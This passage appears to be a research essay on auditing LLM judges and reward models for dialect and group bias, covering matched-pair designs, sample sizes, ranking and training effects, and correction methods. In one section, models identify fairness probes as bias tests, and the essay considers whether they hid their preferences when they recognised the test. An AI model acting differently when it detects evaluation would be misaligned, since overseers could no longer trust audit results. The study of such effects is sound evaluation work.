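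Here p is 1 and q is 600/1,600, or .375, so the formula predicts an observed difference of 0.10. The actual observed difference is four times as large, and dividing it by p − q to correct it gives 0.64, which is even further from the true difference. The error can also go the other way. If the grader instead penalised 400 of the texts that the classifier had missed, perhaps for phrases that the classifier doesn't recognise, the auditor would observe a difference of 0.10 in favour of Black writers.

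Dialect is still the right label for auditing how a grader treats dialect, and the 0.40 in the example is a correct and useful measure of that. It is misleading only if someone reports it as the average effect on Black writers, most of whose texts in the example contain no dialect.

### Matched pairs

With matched pairs, auditors don't need to know anyone's real group, because they choose the cue themselves. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, for example, the cue was the user's name.

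The judge in that study was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on racial and ethnic stereotypes. OpenAI balanced the raters by gender for questions about gender and by race for questions about race.

The figure for gender is hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters found a harmful stereotype. If they found harmful stereotypes in 5% of cases, a judge that never found any would agree with them 95% of the time. GPT-4o also detected fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. ChatGPT may produce fewer of them, or GPT-4o may be worse at recognising them. GPT-4o's lower agreement with the human raters on race makes the second explanation plausible.

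The way an auditor sets up matched pairs can also affect the result. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, the same language models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same thing happens in hiring, lending and hospital triage. For each setting, they paired each of 12 invented profiles with 40 names chosen to suggest a race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four.

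The reversal did not recur. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned group comparisons was statistically significant. In hiring, applications with Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the advantage the benchmark had reported. A larger follow-up ruled out a penalty as large as the benchmark's in hiring rankings, but the loan and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule one out. The models could also give ties, whereas the original test had forced them to choose an order, so forced choices might still produce the reversal.

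When the four applications in a set were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equally every time. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received and asked what its purpose was. The models called these requests fairness or bias tests 89% of the time when answering in their own words, and every time when they could pick that answer from a list.

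The models also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called those sets bias tests just as often. Applications this similar deserve equal ranks anyway, so the ties are not evidence that the models are fair, or that they recognised the test and hid their preferences.

Vohra and Ravikiran got around this by disguising the test. Each set contained four applications of different quality, and the names rotated so that each racial group's names appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position on the list. No single request revealed the purpose, but any advantage for one group would show up over 150 sets. When the models weren't offered a list of possible answers, they identified a disguised request as a bias test only 2% of the time. When they could pick that answer from a list, they chose it for 70% of the disguised sets,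 but also for 74% of similar sets with no racial difference, so the list seems to have prompted the answer.

In the rankings, being listed first helped an applicant by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between racial groups was 0.049. The margins of error are too wide to be certain that position matters more. The researchers also planted artificial group differences in the triage rankings to test what the method could detect. A planted difference of 0.50 was measured as 0.48, but one of 0.10 was measured as 0.08 with a margin of error that included zero, so the audit could miss small differences.

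In a subset of the hiring test, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white applicants. This apparent effect came from using different applications for the two groups' names. When both groups' names were on the same applications, the effect was −0.01 points.

The models in this study judged job, loan and hospital cases, not chatbot answers, but the disguised design would suit an LLM judge. An auditor could put different user names on prompts and rotate the names across good, average and poor answers. The main limitation is that a name suggests social class as well as race. Dialect is an alternative cue, but it needs better translations than the software-generated ones Mire and colleagues used.

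### Simulated raters

Having a language model play raters from each group would produce ratings but not group labels for the texts, so it would not show whose prompts a grader treats unfairly. The method also works poorly. Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings away from that group's.

*Beyond Demographics* reports that fine-tuning language models on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings. Fine-tuning on each person's own ratings helped much more. To simulate raters well, it seems a developer would first need to recruit them and collect some of their ratings.

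Researchers can recruit real people on a large scale. HUMAINE had 23,404 raters, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* mentions a preference dataset from Meta for which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries.

### How many texts an audit needs

The number of texts depends on the size of the difference that the auditor wants to detect and on how much machine and human scores disagree about individual texts. For two groups of the same size,

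texts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where d is the gap change and s is the spread (standard deviation) of the machine-human differences within each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With a spread of 0.8 standard deviations and a gap change of 0.10, the result is about 1,000 human-scored texts per group. With half as many, the auditor would miss the difference about half the time.

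| Audit, with a spread of 0.8 | Human-scored texts needed |
|---|---|
| Gap change of 0.10, correct labels | About 1,000 per group |
| Gap change of 0.05, correct labels | About 4,000 per group |
| Gap change of 0.10, proxy labels with p = .8 and q = .2 | About 2,800 per group |
| Gap change of 0.10, correct labels, random sample with 5% from one group | About 10,600 in total |

Proxy labels therefore save less money than they seem to. In the third row, the observed difference shrinks to 0.06, so the auditor has to pay for nearly three times as many human scores. Paying people to report their groups may be cheaper. The last row shows why an auditor should recruit more people from small groups instead of relying on a random sample.

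These figures also assume that every text comes from a different person. PRISM has 8,011 conversations but only 1,500 participants, or about five each. If the grading errors on one person's texts correlate at even .10, the auditor needs about 40% more texts.

Even large datasets can contain little data on small groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE votes on 15 models and lists between 1,392 and 14,266 votes per ethnic group. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the smallest group supplies about 13 votes per pair on average. That group's votes may be enough to test whether a judge agrees with the group overall, but not whether it disagrees with the group on a particular pair of models.

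Matched pairs need far fewer texts because both versions have the same content, so most of the noise cancels out. If a grader's scores for the two versions typically differ by 0.3 standard deviations, about 70 pairs are enough to detect an average difference of 0.10. The pairs should still cover many kinds of request, or the result may hold only for the few kinds the auditor chose.

Several organisations could also combine their data. Realistic requests are often private, and a hospital or employer may hold too few for its own audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* proposes a system in which each auditor keeps its requests and shares only the number from each group and the number of positive decisions. To measure a gap change, the auditors could share, for each group, the number of texts and the sum of the machine-minus-human score differences. However, they would have to trust one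 another's figures. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest auditors made an unfair model look fair by inventing their counts.

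## When a group-linked grading error changes a conclusion about a model

Detecting a change of 0.10 standard deviations in the gap between groups can take 1,000 human-scored texts per group, so a developer may reasonably ask beforehand whether an error of that size would change any decision. That depends on how the developer uses the scores. The error can cancel out in a comparison of two chatbots but distort a comparison of how well one chatbot serves two groups.

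### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a grader takes half a point off every answer to a prompt in African American Language (AAL), whatever the answer says. Two chatbots answer the same prompts, a fifth of which are in AAL. Each chatbot loses 0.1 points on average, so

measured difference = (quality of chatbot 1 − 0.1) − (quality of chatbot 2 − 0.1) = true difference

The error also cancels within each prompt, because both answers lose the same half point. A developer who only wants to know which chatbot is better can ignore it.

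This works only if the deduction is the same for every answer. Suppose chatbot 1 is better by 0.2 points on the 80% of prompts in standard English, and chatbot 2 is better by 1.0 point on the 20% in AAL. Chatbot 2 is then better overall by 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.04 points. If the grader's scores reflect only half of any difference in quality on AAL prompts, chatbot 1 scores higher overall by 0.06 points. Errors like this probably occur, since Mire and colleagues found that reward models picked the better answer less often when the whole exchange was in AAL.

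A group-linked grading error does not cancel out when a developer compares how well one chatbot serves two groups. If both groups get answers worth 7.0 but the grader scores one group's answers half a point too low, the results will be 7.0 and 6.5, and the developer may spend months on a problem that doesn't exist. A developer who asks only whether a new version has narrowed the gap is fairly safe, because a constant error affects both the old gap and the new one by the same amount.

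A deduction for the language of the answer is different again, because two chatbots can answer the same prompt in different varieties.

### A worked ranking example

Two chatbots are equally good, and both deserve an average of 7.0. A fifth of the prompts are in a dialect. Chatbot 1 always replies in standard English, while chatbot 2 replies in dialect to half of the dialect prompts. The grader takes 0.5 points off any reply in dialect. Then

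false difference = share of dialect prompts × difference in how often the chatbots reply in dialect × deduction

which is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05 points. Chatbot 2 gets 6.95 and falls behind a chatbot that is no better.

Language models differ in how much dialect they use, although perhaps not by so much in AAL. In a multiple-choice test in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Gemma-3 chose the AAL continuation of an AAL text 63.4% of the time and Phi-4 only 40.1%. Ordinary chatbot replies contain much less dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far replies take up the features of a user's variety. A score of 0 means that a chatbot replies no differently to the dialect and standard versions of a request, and 1 means that its replies differ as much as the requests do. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for AAL, but between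 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. A grader that penalised Pidgin could therefore change how those chatbots rank in an evaluation with many Nigerian users.

A false difference of 0.05 matters when the chatbots are nearly tied and the evaluation is large. Suppose the two chatbots' scores on the same prompt typically differ by 2 points in either direction. With 500 prompts, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be noise. With 10,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to 0.04 and the false difference becomes statistically significant. Adding prompts reduces noise but not bias, so this error is most likely to appear as a finding in the largest evaluations.

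A difference of 0.05 points on a ten-point scale can also matter if a company has a fixed rule, such as releasing a new version only if it scores at least as high as the old one. Otherwise, most users would never notice a difference that small.

### Training on the grades

A small deduction can do more damage in training, because training keeps adjusting the model towards higher scores. As in a ranking, a deduction that depends only on who wrote the prompt cancels out, but one for the reply's language does not.

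Suppose a chatbot replies to dialect prompts in dialect half the time, and its replies are equally good in both varieties, but the reward model scores the dialect ones 0.5 lower. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the model that best balances reward and penalty has

new odds of a dialect reply = old odds × e^(−0.5/β)

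Dialect replies fall from 50% to 27% with a β of 0.5, and to under 1% with a β of 0.1. So a deduction that lowers a chatbot's ranking score by 0.05 points can almost eliminate its dialect replies.

Without such a penalty, a model gets the highest average reward by always giving the kind of answer that scores highest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies maximizing average reward as one reason models' answers narrow even when several kinds of answer are valid.

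*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes a similar effect with whole languages. Models that were supposed to reason in the language of the prompt abruptly switched to English during reinforcement learning, and their accuracy jumped as they did. Reasoning in English earned more reward, so the switch didn't require a reward biased against the other languages. An extra reward for staying in the prompt's language prevented the switch but reduced the gain in accuracy.

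For dialect, the most direct measurements come from Kou and colleagues. They studied ten families of open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Some families then went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

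One model, OLMo-2-7B, adopted a user's British spelling at a rate of 0.171 before fine-tuning, 0.120 after fine-tuning and 0.058 after DPO. For AAL, the rate was only 0.022 before fine-tuning and close to zero after it, so the model had practically stopped replying in AAL before preference training. It could still do so, since it used AAL features at 57% of their authentic rate when asked to reply in the user's variety.

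Kou and colleagues then looked for a bias that the replies no longer showed. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and checked which one DPO had made more likely. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply had been before DPO, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in all ten families.

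This is good evidence that preference training treats varieties differently, but it has some weaknesses. The researchers chose this comparison after registering their plans. The planned analysis gave results in the same direction in nine families, but they were statistically clear in only two. Without the adjustment, the result reversed in one family. The study also doesn't show that a biased grader was responsible, since DPO learns from whatever preferences are in the data.

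Kou and colleagues also changed the preferences themselves. They repeated DPO on a small model, OLMo-2-1B, after adding pairs in which the preferred answer was an AAL or Singlish version of the rejected one. Adding 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the data, did not detectably change the model's use of dialect features that the pairs had not covered. Adding 60,000 pairs, or 33%, raised its use of those features by 0.043 on average compared with a control, though the rise varied from 0.023 to 0.090 between training runs.

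Preferences can therefore change how much dialect a model uses, but it took many preference pairs. If reducing dialect use also takes many pairs, a grader that errs on a few dialect pairs may do little harm. The added pairs also led the model to use dialect with people who had written in standard English. A set that also rewarded standard English replies to standard English prompts caused no detectable increase in this behavior.

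*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) traced dialect differences through the building of a language model, from splitting text into tokens to the final answers. During initial training, a model adjusts its internal settings after each text. Yang computed the adjustments that nine models would make for the same problem in standard English and in AAL. The two adjustments were less alike (a similarity of 0.35) than those for two unrelated texts in standard English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect as switching to AAL. Replacing the models' tokens with single characters did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap, so how models split up words is probably not the main cause.

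Yang also gave ten reward models the correct answer to a problem written in either variety. Eight scored the answer differently depending on the variety. On average, the reward models favoured standard English on algorithm problems and AAL on logic and planning problems, but all the effects were small.

These differences are weak evidence about training, because only the prompt changed and a constant bonus for one version of a prompt would cancel out. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the study cannot show where the bias enters.

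Two other studies suggest that graders are not the main source of group differences in models. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested how well models understood conversations between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Models not yet trained to follow instructions did about equally badly with all three groups. Further training improved results for every group, but most for American English, and this gap had already appeared after fine-tuning on example answers.

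*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often OLMo-2-1B found a stereotyped sentence more likely than a less stereotyped one. The rate was 59.1% after fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO and between 59% and 60% throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. Later training apparently doesn't shift every kind of bias, though this result comes from one small model and concerns stereotypes rather than dialect.

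### What to do after a failed audit

If an audit finds an error that matters, the developer has several options:

| Response | What it fixes | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use human scores and let the machine check them | The machine's score no longer enters the result | At least one human score per text | The machine affects which texts get a second human score |
| Correct the scores using a small sample with better scores | The average error for each model | Better scores for perhaps 5% of answers | Group errors that cancel out, and any bias in the better scores |
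| Shrink the scores and add noise | Too much confidence in small differences | Real differences shrink too | A penalty in the same direction |
| Change the rubric | Penalties caused by unclear instructions | Little, apart from a new audit | Penalties that the grader applies anyway |
| Retrain the grader | Some learned preferences | Many new human preferences | Biases from the underlying language model |
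| Report results by group | Averages that hide poor service | Group labels | The grading error itself |

ETS long used e-rater to check human scores on GRE essays, without counting e-rater's own scores in the results. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. One person scored each essay, and that score stood if e-rater's score was close to it. Otherwise a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. If those differed by more than a point, ETS obtained another human score.

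Using e-rater to check a single human rater was nearly as accurate as using two human raters, and it required fewer human ratings. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) reports a test with 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The test compared different ways of scoring one sitting against the result from the other, which was based on at least four human ratings per person. With one rater per essay, the two results were within half a point of each other for 72.9% of people, and with two raters, for 76.6%. With one rater checked by e-rater, the figure was 75.5%, and a second rating was needed only about 15% of the time.

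Combining the human and e-rater scores did best, at 77.7%, but it would have put e-rater's group errors into people's results. A simple average would have raised scores for issue essays from mainland China by more than 0.2 points. Bridgeman and colleagues saw this as a reason to prefer the check.

Ramineni and Williamson conclude that the check prevented e-rater's errors from harming test-takers' scores. But those errors can still affect scores slightly. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and human raters give it a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. E-rater gives it a 4. If the two scores differ by more than one point, a second human reads the essay; otherwise the first human score stands. Only essays given a 2 are read again, and averaging the two human scores raises their expected score to 2.5. Essays given a 4 keep it, so the overall expected score is 3.125 instead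 of 3. Averaging the human and machine scores would have made it 3.5.

ETS also tested the procedure with a deliberately biased version of e-rater. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) reported in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* that 5% to 8% more essays needed extra human scores. The final scores agreed better with fully human scoring, presumably because people had read more of the essays. With this design, a worse machine mostly raises the programme's scoring costs rather than lowering test-takers' scores.

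GRE essay scoring seems to have changed since then. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining human and machine scores. In *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, the test-preparation company PrepScholar describes a procedure that averages the two when they closely agree.

An AI developer could use the older design for a few hundred answers that will decide whether a model is released. It would be too expensive for a leaderboard with 10,000 answers and unworkable for training, where a grader may score millions.

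**Correction from a small sample.** Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose something cheaper, which works much like correction with anchor essays. A more trusted scorer than the LLM judge, such as an expert, scores a small random sample of the answers. The developer uses the sample to learn what trusted score each judge score usually corresponds to, converts all the judge's scores, and adds a correction for the remaining average error:

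corrected average = average converted score + average of (trusted score − converted score) in the sample

The developer then checks the conversion on a few trusted scores for each model. If a model's average error is clearly not zero, the developer has to either redo the conversion for that model or leave its average score out of the report.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. With trusted scores for 5% of the answers, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order, at about a fourteenth of the cost of scoring every answer that way. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful chatbot that the judge had overrated. In 50 runs, ordinary 95% confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value.

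The trusted scorer in these tests was GPT-5, not a person. If both GPT-5 and the judge marked down dialect, the correction would preserve the penalty. Landesberg and Narayan note that an average error of zero for a model doesn't guarantee accurate scores within subgroups. They suggest a developer can run the check separately for different groups of users.

In the worked ranking example, checking the dialect replies separately would take far fewer trusted scores than checking all of chatbot 2's replies. The grader's error on chatbot 2 averages 0.05 points because only a tenth of its replies are in dialect. If the trusted and converted scores typically differ by 1 point, the developer would need about 3,100 trusted scores to have an 80% chance of detecting an error that small. The error on the dialect replies alone is 0.5 points, so about 30 trusted scores would be enough. The developer can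 find those replies by reading or searching the text, without knowing anything about the users.

**Bias-bounded scoring.** Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, need no human scores at all. They change something about an answer that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting, and measure how far the judge's scores move. They then pull all the scores towards the middle and add random noise, so that

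probability (such a change moves the scores by more than τ) ≤ δ

where the developer chooses the tolerance τ and the acceptable risk δ. In tests with four LLM judges on a 500-question benchmark, the adjusted results kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

This could stop a developer from making too much of a tiny lead, but it doesn't make the grader fair. Pulling scores halfway to the middle would cut a dialect penalty from 0.5 points to 0.25, but it would also halve every real difference, so a chatbot that fell in the ranking because of the penalty would not move back up. Adding random noise would not reduce the penalty on average, because the noise averages out to zero. The formal guarantee also covers a change to only one answer at a time, whereas a dialect penalty affects many answers at once. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee accuracy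 and can miss a bias larger than the ones the developer measured.

Rewriting the grader's rubric is the easiest fix to try. But Siedahmed and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o not to penalise dialect can raise other scores too, so a developer has to repeat the audit after any change to the wording.

Retraining a reward model costs more and may not be enough. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on two different language models kept different biases towards words about personal agency or community. More preference data narrowed the difference, but it was still striking in some reward models after more than 630,000 preferences. The study didn't test for dialect bias, which could be easier or harder to correct.

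A developer can publish average scores for each group of users or each language variety, as some researchers already want developers to do for each kind of task. This helps when a good overall average hides poor service to a small group. But any grading error stays in the results, and readers will mistake it for a fault in the chatbot. Reporting by group therefore makes the grader's accuracy more important, so it can't replace an audit.

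### Separate adjustments for each group

A seemingly simpler correction is to measure each group's average error and adjust that group's scores by that amount. In the earlier example of a grader that penalised dialect, Black writers' scores were 0.16 standard deviations too low on average, so adding 0.16 to each of them would remove the average error.

But the error is rarely the same for everyone in a group. In that example, the penalty fell only on the 40% of texts that contained dialect, which each lost 0.40. After the adjustment, the dialect texts are still 0.24 too low and the others are 0.16 too high. The adjustment would also give different scores to a Black writer and a white writer who submitted identical essays in standard English, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

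The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law doesn't cover chatbot rankings, but it shows how strongly people can object to such adjustments. Supporters of adjusting scores could reply that leaving a known error uncorrected also treats people differently because of their group, though less visibly.

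With model outputs, a developer can avoid much of this dispute by adjusting for the language of the text instead of the identity of a person. Adding 0.5 points to dialect replies would restore the tie in the worked ranking example without using anyone's race. The same correction is riskier in training. If the real penalty on some replies is only 0.3, adding 0.5 makes them score higher than equally good replies without dialect, and the chatbot may start using dialect with people who don't want it.

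### Matching the audit to the use

These differences are a reason to choose an audit based on how the scores will be used. A developer who ranks chatbots on the same prompts could start by counting how often each one replies in dialect. If they do so equally often, a fixed deduction for dialect won't change their ranking, and the remaining concern is whether the grader identifies good answers equally well in each variety. A developer who trains on the scores could check whether the reward model scores one variety higher, using about 70 pairs of replies to the same prompts that are identical except for the variety. Only a developer who wants to compare the service that different groups get would need something close to the full essay-scoring audit, with group labels and around 1,000 human scores per group.

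One objection is that this saves less work than it appears to. Companies often use the same judge for several purposes, and scores collected for a leaderboard can later become training data. Someone would have to track every use and order a new audit whenever one changed. A large company might find it simpler to do the full audit once. At five minutes per text, scoring 2,000 texts takes about 170 hours, which is manageable for a company that trains its own models. The human scores remain useful when the judge changes, because only the new judge has to score the texts. They become less useful when new chatbots write differently from the ones in the sample.

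For a small team, 170 hours could be the entire evaluation budget, and it might be better to use that time to test whether the grader favors long answers or whichever answer comes first. The team can still calculate how large a group error would have to be to change its conclusion. If a fifth of the prompts are in dialect and the best chatbot leads by 0.3 points, a fixed deduction for dialect replies would have to be at least 1.5 points to account for that lead, even if the runner-up always replied to those prompts in dialect and the leader never did.
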